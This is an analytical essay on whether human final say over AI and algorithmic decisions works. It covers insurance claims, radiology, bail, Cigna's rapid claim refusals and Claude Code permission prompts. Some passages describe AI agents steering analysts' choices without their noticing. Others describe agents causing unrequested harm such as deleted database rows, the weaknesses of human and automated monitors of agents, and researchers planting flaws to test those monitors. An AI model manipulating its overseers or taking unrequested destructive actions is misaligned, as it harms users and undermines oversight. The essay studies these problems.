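How many governments must agree to a limit on AI decisions depends on the market. California could require a physician's decision from the health insurers it regulates without any other state's agreement. AI developers and armies compete across borders, and Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic about limits there. They argue that if only some countries limit what AI may decide, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have least control, and that the more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, though possibly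 important ones.

According to Anthropic, a joint pause in AI development would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A company that paused alone would mainly change who was in the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a missile agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as proof that countries can verify such promises. But it notes that such arrangements took decades to build, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

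A final-decision rule may be even harder to verify. An inspector can look for a data centre that is still running, but real and token review can leave the same signatures. Suppose our 20 reviewers spend their 7.2 minutes on each claim, while a competitor with as many claims spends 30 seconds on each and so needs only two reviewers. Both insurers comply on paper, but the one that reviews properly pays ten times as many people. To remove that disadvantage, regulators would have to do more than put every insurer under the same legal duty. They would have to measure something closer to the review itself, such as how many errors the reviewers catch.

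The rule also needs political support. Ghaffary reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI "a hoax". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Competition is a reason to doubt that, because each company would have to trust its rivals to keep a promise that no one could enforce.

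### Owners who do not make each decision

Another reply is that people can keep power without deciding much themselves. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers and can still replace those managers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes critical of Kulveit and colleagues, applies this to AI. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. An owner could compete by letting AI run her business with no oversight, so competition gives her no reason to give up ownership.

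*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also gives reasons to doubt that competition would trap the people at the top. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so only a few dozen people would need to cooperate. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish a rival who breaks an agreement, and honest AI advisers could warn them if they were losing control. But the notes also describe a world in which this fails, where about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete to sell systems that flatter their users, and most people stop wanting to hear warnings.

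All of this requires AI that reliably does what its owners want and tells them the truth. An owner who leaves everything to AI, like Aghion and Tirole's principal when she never investigates, depends on its interests matching her own and may be unable to tell whether they do. The notes state this condition explicitly, and by their reasoning the reply would probably fail without it.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's objection that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example only partly supports the objection, because the power went to other people. It does show that owners can lose influence without losing their property if other kinds of property grow much faster.

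Even if the reply is right, it protects only people who own something or hold office. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that power will probably end up in very few hands. It guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that works as intended. Our insurer's shareholders might keep full control of a company in which no person ever reads a claim, but their control would not help a claimant who wants someone to look at her roof.

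### Making mistakes expensive enough

Liability could make review worth paying for even where rivals are free to drop it. In the earlier example, spending ten more minutes reviewing each recommended refusal cost the office €8 and prevented an expected loss of €30. But claimants bear that loss, so the office saves money only if it would otherwise have to compensate them.

The extra review would save the office €30 if every wrongly refused claimant got full compensation for her loss. Since the review costs €8, it pays for itself only if more than about 27% of them do. If one in ten gets her €2,000, the review saves only €3, and an office that cares only about profit will drop it. To make the review worthwhile at that rate, courts would have to award each successful claimant more than €5,300. Or the law could make errors easier to discover and prove, for example by requiring insurers to tell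 claimants why they refused their claims.

Liability is also a weak deterrent against very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A company whose AI could cause a disaster has little extra reason to prevent damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance can help if insurers can estimate the risk, but for a new kind of AI accident they may have no earlier cases to use.

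Liability also rewards anything that reduces losses, whether or not a person does it. If better software cut the share of wrong refusals from 3% to 0.3%, the same ten minutes of review would prevent a loss of only €3. The office would stop paying for the review even if it had to compensate every claimant in full. People who want review only to reduce errors might accept that, but those who think a claimant is owed a human decision would need a separate rule that requires one. At any error rate, liability gives the office a reason to keep reviewers only if they catch mistakes.

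## Do people with the final say catch the machine's errors?

Researchers can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some in an experiment, though the conditions are artificial. They can also study past real decisions, but then they often don't know which of the machine's proposals were wrong. Reviewers have generally looked worse at catching errors in experiments than at work.

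### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. For each scan, the radiologist chose a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

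| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The last column combines the 28 right suggestions with the 12 wrong ones. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, and the two less experienced groups did worse. They missed most of the errors and also did not follow about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

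Software that is wrong on 30% of scans, as it was in this experiment, would probably not stay in use for long, and no patient's health depended on the radiologists' answers. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't measure how often these radiologists would have misread the same 12 scans without suggestions. Still, the gap between the two conditions is very large. Older research found a smaller effect. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* mentions a review in which wrong machine advice raised the number of incorrect human decisions by about a quarter.

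*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. Half the doctors could consult ChatGPT recommendations that were sound in every case. The other half could consult recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points, to roughly 62%.

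That is much better than the radiologists managed, although the two experiments scored answers differently. The doctors could ignore the model, and all had about 20 hours of training in using AI. They still did worse than colleagues who got good advice, so the training did not remove the problem.

### When a coin decides what the agent prefers

The 86% figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite comes from a trial by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The original paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the missing baseline. In the trial, 50 analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) worked with an AI coding agent on data from an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms, and each analyst had to recommend extending it to every farm or closing it. The board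 wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4%.

To reach a recommendation, the analyst had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. Each choice had two reasonable options. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the analyst didn't know this. The agent argued honestly for its option and had to give it up if the evidence went against it.

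Analysts agreed with the agent 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so analysts who ignored it would have agreed half the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice, from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity. On average, analysts picked a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the other. Unless some analysts chose an option just to defy the agent, the difference between these rates means that about 72% of the choices would have been reversed if the coin had landed the other way.

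Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already taken a side when the agent made its case switched 60% of the time if it disagreed with them and 6% of the time if it agreed.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closing it, a difference that could be chance in a trial this small. By then the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, but the agent had helped to shape that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

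Few analysts seem to have noticed how much the agent influenced them. Herdağdelen and colleagues report that more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect.

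This is strong evidence of deference but little evidence about whether people catch errors, because neither option was wrong. An analyst with no firm view who accepts a good argument for one of two reasonable methods has arguably done nothing foolish. Deference becomes harmful if thousands of analysts use the same model and it always favors the same method, because their agreement would then look like independent confirmation. The researchers also made the agents' preferences stronger than normal, so the agents may have less influence in everyday use.

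In the trial, six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without an agent made serious errors in method or coding, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The groups are not comparable, because the analysts chose which to join and those who worked alone had less experience on average. Even so, the agent may well have improved the work while also taking over most of its judgement calls.

Written reasons may increase deference even when they don't improve the decision. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard working paper, reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's verdict on each entry, and some saw the verdict with a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators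 with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to match the model's verdict than those who worked alone, and the effect was strongest when the verdict was to reject.

Evaluators followed the AI's verdict more often when it came with a rationale. Judged against later in-depth assessments by experts, evaluators screened better with the AI's verdict than without it, but adding a rationale brought no further improvement. The rationale apparently persuaded people about as well when the verdict was bad as when it was good. A reviewer at our insurance office who gets a fluent paragraph with each recommendation may therefore feel better informed but catch fewer errors than one who gets only the recommendation.

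### When the child-welfare score was wrong

Workers who take reports of child neglect did better at catching a faulty tool's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report needs an investigation, and software shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the calculation, so some of the scores differed from what the model should have shown. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) were able to study this period as something close to an experiment.

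*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that the tool changed what workers decided, but that they were less likely to follow the score when it was miscalculated, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could sometimes tell that a low score did not fit what they knew.

"Wrong" here means that the score differed from the model's correct output, which may itself have misjudged the child. The study therefore shows that workers distinguished better scores from worse ones, but not how often they caught wrong decisions. Later research in the same county suggests that workers narrowed a racial gap when they departed from the score. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), estimate that the software alone would have produced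 a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward. With workers deciding, the gap was 9%. The effect on accuracy was less clear.

### Radiologists and 32,501 lung scans

The most quoted recent evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from Northwell Health, a New York hospital network. Its researchers looked at 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that radiologists and the AI tool agreed on 97.8% of the scans. When they disagreed, the radiologist was right 88.7% of the time, according to Respiratory Therapy.

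The published percentages allow a rough reconstruction of the disagreements.

| What the AI reported | Scans where the radiologist disagreed | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clot | about 190 | about 160 | about 30 |
| No clot | about 530 | about 475 | about 55 |

The radiologists made about 85 mistakes on these scans, while the AI alone would have made about 635. The network probably would not have done better by letting the AI decide. The radiologists found hundreds of clots that the AI had missed and raised comparatively few false alarms of their own.

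The catch rate is still unknown. If a radiologist and the AI both miss a clot, the scan counts towards the 97.8% agreement. If they were both wrong on another 200 scans, the radiologists would have caught about 635 of the AI's 835 errors, or 76%. If they were both wrong on 600, the catch rate would be about 51%. We can learn from disagreements whether overrides do more good than harm, but to learn how many errors get through, someone has to re-examine cases on which the human and the AI agreed.

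"Override" is also a slightly misleading word here. Radiologists read every scan, so one who finds a clot that the software missed has mostly done her ordinary job. Her task differs from that of a claims reviewer who starts from a recommendation and checks whether it looks reasonable. The setting was probably favourable too, since AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes a network of 19 hospitals with a dedicated process for overseeing the tool's quality.

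The World Economic Forum article uses the study to argue that companies should value experienced staff because their judgement improves with age. The agreement rates cover a whole hospital network without separating experienced radiologists from junior ones, so they cannot show whether it does.

In another study of pulmonary embolism, Zentefis (2026) followed a similar tool for longer, covering more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Over the whole period, they accepted 84% of its positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

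The fall in the share of positive findings rejected, from 30% to 12%, could mean that radiologists learned the tool was usually right, or that they checked less carefully. If 12% of the tool's positive findings were false throughout, the early radiologists rejected far too many. If 30% were false, at least 18 in every 100 positive findings by the second year were false alarms that a radiologist had accepted. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring about disastrous errors, but mortality is too coarse a measure to reveal a modest rise in wrong diagnoses. Each radiologist was also reading nearly twice as many scans a month by the end, so both explanations may be partly true.

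### Judges who depart from the score

Judges often override risk scores. American courts keep records of what released defendants do next, but they cannot record what detained defendants would have done if released, so it is hard to tell whether an override was a mistake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a way around this problem for bail decisions by using differences in how readily judges release people.

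"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. An average across all judges would hide this group, and a court that banned overrides because of that average would lose the group's better decisions.

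Some departures from a risk score look like errors only because the judge is weighing more than the risk the score measures. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people seem less to blame for what they do. A judge who departs from the score for that reason may still have predicted the risk accurately.

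A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared judges' cash bail decisions with and without a risk score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that seeing the score did not make the decisions more accurate. But replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate. An early version of the paper also found that the score recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white arrestees than for white ones.

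When people have the final say, their discretion can narrow or widen racial disparities. Allegheny County's hotline workers narrowed one, while Green found that some judges widened one by treating Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

### People and AI together against either alone

The obvious test of a rule that puts a person above the machine is whether the two together do better than whichever of them is better alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It found that, on average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

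The average combines two opposite results. Adding the AI usually improved on people's results when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the AI's results worse when the AI alone was better. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone in tasks that involved choosing between set options, as a claims reviewer does. They did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, though only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

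Two of the experiments help show why. In one, people and AI tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the other they identified birds in photographs. I estimated the last two columns by assuming that the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated. These columns cover only cases where one would have been right and the other wrong.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | How often the better party was right | How often the person chose the right side |
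|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 69% | about 60% |
| Birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 61% | about 86% |

A person and an AI together beat the better of the two only if, when they disagree, the person picks the right answer more often than the better one is right. In the hotel review task, always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of disagreements. People chose correctly in about 60%, which lowered the team's overall accuracy by four percentage points. In the bird task, people could tell quite well when the AI was right about something they had missed and when it was wrong.

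Catching the machine's errors gets harder as AI systems improve, because the AI is right in more of the cases where it and the person disagree. Most of the systems in the meta-analysis are now several years old, and newer ones are stronger, so AI probably outperforms people on more tasks today.

Studies of language models have mostly found similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but did not use them much, which is the opposite of the deference in the coin-flip trial.

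Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found the same underuse among professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as separate pieces of evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Showing them the AI's prediction did not reliably improve their diagnoses, but showing them the patient's history did. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

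Breast screening is an important exception, since a radiologist with AI found more cancers in the Swedish MASAI trial than two radiologists did without it. At Northwell, radiologists and AI together also appear to have found more pulmonary embolisms than either would have alone. AuntMinnie's *Large study finds benefit for AI in acute pulmonary embolism* first reports that 12.5% of the positive cases were found only by the radiologist and 3% only by the AI, although its later percentages imply a smaller contribution from the AI. In both settings, radiologists looked at the images themselves and could add to what the software had found.

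### When an override is likely to be right

A reviewer who disagrees with good software should usually doubt herself first. Suppose the claims software is right 97% of the time. Before the reviewer looks at a file, the odds are 97 to 3 that the software's recommendation is right. Overriding it is more likely to be right than wrong only if what she finds in the file is more than about 32 times (97 ÷ 3) as likely to turn up when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right.

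A feeling that the claimant sounds honest is far too weak to justify overturning a refusal, but a plumber's report misread by the software is easily strong enough. If wrongly refusing a claim is ten times as bad as wrongly paying one, the threshold for overturning a refusal drops to about 3, so weaker evidence can justify it.

The studies fit reasonably well with the idea that people catch the machine's errors when they have information it lacks or has misread. This seems to me the condition with the most support, though no experiment has varied it across all these kinds of work. Hotline workers had heard the caller, and the best bail judges seemed to have information about defendants that the algorithm lacked. Patient histories helped radiologists, but AI predictions did not. The coin-flip analysts had the same data as their agent and often formed their views while working with it, so they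 had little that could have alerted them to its errors.

Expertise does not always help people resist a wrong suggestion. It roughly doubled the share of scans that radiologists got right despite a wrong suggestion, but it made no reliable difference to the analysts. The Transmitter describes two older findings. In one, the six most skilled of 50 professional mammogram readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. In the other, manipulated asking prices swayed experienced estate agents' valuations of houses as much as students', though most of the agents denied being influenced and the students admitted it.

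Expertise can make an error visible. Gaube and colleagues hold that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether her intervention works. An experienced radiologist can recognise a clot because it shows on the scan. But a choice between two defensible methods contains no error to find, so an expert can only prefer one of them, and people seem to give up such preferences easily.

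Reviewers in our office are therefore likely to be much more useful on some claims than on others. A reviewer who reads the plumber's report and the policy herself can catch a misreading. If she reads only the software's summary of both, she may be unable to see the mistake. When the question is one like the value of a ten-year-old kitchen, she will probably accept the software's figure and later remember it as her own. Writing down her own figure before she sees the software's might help, though the analysts who had already taken a side still switched in most cases when the agent argued against them.

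Even skilled reviewers of AI agents' work inside AI companies are in a particularly difficult position, because much of what they know about a case comes from the kind of system they are checking. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, an AI summarises the flagged records before a human safety reviewer reads them. Apollo Research has planted flaws in agents' records to see what automated monitors miss at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

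## Does pressure for speed turn review into routine approval?

A reviewer who is able to spot the software's mistakes will still miss them if her employer gives her no time to look. An employer that considers only its own costs will pay for a check if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *K*

where *p* is the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the chance that a check catches a wrong one, *L* the employer's own loss from an error that gets through, and *K* the cost of the check.

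Suppose a check in our insurance office costs $4, about what the office pays for 7.2 minutes of a reviewer's time, and catches 80% of errors. Assume for simplicity that every error is a wrongful refusal, which costs the claimant $3,000 and the insurer $200, mostly for handling complaints and paying the few claimants who persist. Checking then saves the insurer money only if more than 2.5% of recommendations are wrong (0.025 × 0.8 × $200 = $4). But a check saves claimants more than $4 on average as long as the error rate is above about 0.17%. Between those two rates, checks prevent more losses than they cost, but the insurer saves money by dropping them.

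| Wrong recommendations | What a check saves the insurer | What a check saves claimants | Does the insurer check? | Errors that get through per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $6.40 | $96 | Yes | 8 |
| 3% | $4.80 | $72 | Yes | 6 |
| 2% | $3.20 | $48 | No | 20 |
| 1% | $1.60 | $24 | No | 10 |
| 0.5% | $0.80 | $12 | No | 5 |
| 0.1% | $0.16 | $2.40 | No | 1 |

Better software can therefore leave claimants worse off. When the error rate falls from 3% to 2%, the insurer stops checking, and the errors that get through rise from 6 to 20 per 1,000 claims. The insurer gains $800 a day, because it saves $4,000 on checks and loses $3,200 on the 16 errors its reviewers would have caught. Those 16 errors cost claimants $48,000. Claimants are better off than before only if the software's error rate falls below 0.6%.

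A real insurer would know these numbers less well. If it estimates the error rate from complaints, it will probably guess too low and stop checking too early. But it also has a reason to keep checking, because a regulator or newspaper that noticed a pattern of wrongful refusals could cost it far more than $200 per refusal.

### Ten times as many claims

A law that requires a signature on every claim prevents the insurer from dropping the check, but not from shortening it. If the office receives 10,000 claims a day and keeps its 20 reviewers, each claim gets 43 seconds. The check now costs 40 cents. At an error rate of 3%, it pays for itself if it catches only 7% of errors, so the insurer can save money even with a very poor check.

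The time the insurer allows for review depends on how much an extra minute improves the chance of catching an error. A minute of a reviewer's time costs about 56 cents. At a 3% error rate, another minute saves the insurer money only if it raises that chance by more than 9 percentage points, but a rise of 0.6 points would benefit claimants enough to justify the cost. An insurer that sets review time to suit its own budget will therefore cut many minutes that would have been worth paying for once claimants' losses are counted.

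### Better software and less careful reviewers

The discussion so far assumes that the reviewer does whatever the office pays her to do. In practice she also decides how carefully to check each case, and in Aghion and Tirole's model she has less reason to check carefully as the software improves. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans ask what an organisation should do about this if it can choose both who decides and how good the AI is.

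In their model, the AI's choices match the organisation's interests more closely than the person's do. But the person can learn more about the options if she makes an effort, and the organisation has to give her a reason to do so. An organisation that wants this effort is more likely to leave the decision to her, invest less in making the AI reliable, and adopt an AI that may be biased. A summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger to people falling asleep at the wheel.

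Worse AI could be better for the organisation if its errors keep reviewers alert. Suppose software gets 6% of claims wrong and reviewers are alert enough to catch 80% of those errors. Then 1.2% of claims end up wrong. If software that gets only 3% wrong makes reviewers stop looking, 3% of claims end up wrong. But once the better software gets fewer than 1.2% wrong, the office does better with it even if reviewers are inattentive. Deliberately using worse software would also be hard to defend to a claimant who was refused because of a mistake the office chose not to prevent.

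The model explains why attention might fall but not how fast. Some evidence on that comes from *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws partly on 14 expert interviews and reports that operators review an AI agent's output less critically as it proves useful. Spatola argues that productivity targets make this worse, because an official who questions the system loses time and gains little. If he is right, telling reviewers to be more careful will not help much.

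### What programmers approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long had a final-decision rule by default. It asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so users might be right to approve them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that the same people review more carefully when a decision covers a larger piece of work. Permission requests, by contrast, can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often while the user is doing something else. The comparison is imperfect, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach but have little reason to refuse a harmless command.

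Many users have also set the tool to skip some or all of the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (direct instructions to the computer) run without approval. For 5% of users the rule covered every shell command, and for another 43% it covered any program in a language such as Python, which allows nearly as much. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some point switched off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

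To find out what people catch when they do see the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

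The automated check stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped six that the check allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue still seems likely to explain part of such a large drop.

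In this artificial setting, the testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so *L* was close to zero. A programmer whose company's database was at risk might have read more carefully. But unlike most users, the testers knew that someone was judging their work, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic's comparison also leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones, so the 89% means little without the share of harmless commands the check blocked. Anthropic published no such figure from the experiment for either the testers or the check. In the earlier post, it reported that the automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. Anthropic has since changed the check, and it had no human score on those 52 actions for comparison.

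Records of real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. An AI model rather than a person graded the severity of the harm.

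Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the agent, and an agent that stops less often for permission can do more work. Among its business customers, users of the automated check submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. This interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment and count false alarms, though it doesn't show that the 13.6% figure is wrong.

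From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. Anthropic also still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. It conceded in an earlier post that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request, though the August data suggest that few people do.

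### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna made its claim reviews fast, and patients bore much of the risk. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum, reports that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse screened the claim before a doctor reviewed it. Paying for a cheap test therefore cost less than refusing it.

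Cigna built a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of diagnoses that justify the treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, who refuses it in a batch with many others. According to ProPublica, Cigna's internal records show that its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor said that refusing 50 claims took ten seconds.

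So the doctor's review had protected patients with cheap claims partly by making those claims expensive to refuse, however carefully the doctor read them. Once a signature cost almost nothing, refusing them became profitable. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its staff estimated that this would add about 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. There would have been no savings if each refusal had cost several hundred dollars to process.

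Cigna also expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, if it wrongly refused a $350 test and everyone who appealed won, it would pay back an average of $17.50 per wrongful refusal, plus the cost of handling the appeals. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused, kept appealing until an independent reviewer ruled the test medically necessary, seven months after he had taken it.

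Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it examines automatically, and involves no AI or algorithm. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. Cigna also says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to refuse claims. But ProPublica reports that Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

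A simple list can lead to rubber-stamping as easily as a neural network can, so whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for review. The 94% figure doesn't answer the complaint, which concerns the other 6%. Cigna says its medical directors review those claims, but it is hard to see what a doctor could review in 1.2 seconds. Still, the speed of the refusals doesn't establish how many were wrong. A congressional committee noted that about 80% of appealed refusals under some Cigna plans were overturned, but ProPublica makes clear that this figure concerns requests for approval before treatment under Medicare Advantage, not PxDx.

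Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx, and it limited what they could sue for. According to Courthouse News, the judge let other plaintiffs continue with claims of unfair competition and breach of duty because Cigna's terms required a doctor to assess whether care was necessary. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August shows that the two sides are still gathering evidence, so no court has decided whether the reviews were lawful.

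### Target approvals in Gaza and job seekers in Poland

*Lavender* (2024), a report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes much graver decisions. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, people sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that he was a man. They said that commanders pressed them for more targets, and that these brief checks continued even though the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

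The army denies this. It says it does not use AI to identify militants, that its systems are tools to help analysts, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure rests on testimony from Abraham's anonymous sources, as the army has not published records showing how long its officers took. If the officers are right, the check could have caught only one kind of error, in which the system marked a woman by mistake. The people who would die from the other errors had no way to complain, so the officers' superiors had little reason to allow more time for each check.

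The Polish advisers whose managers discouraged them from changing an algorithm's categories for job seekers worked under milder pressure. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, reported in 2019 that advisers questioned fewer than one in 100 of the algorithm's decisions. That low rate doesn't by itself show that the categories were mostly right, because advisers' reasons included a lack of time to consider the details, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. If an adviser left a wrong category in place to avoid trouble with her manager, the job seeker bore the consequences.

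### Twice the code and no more reverts

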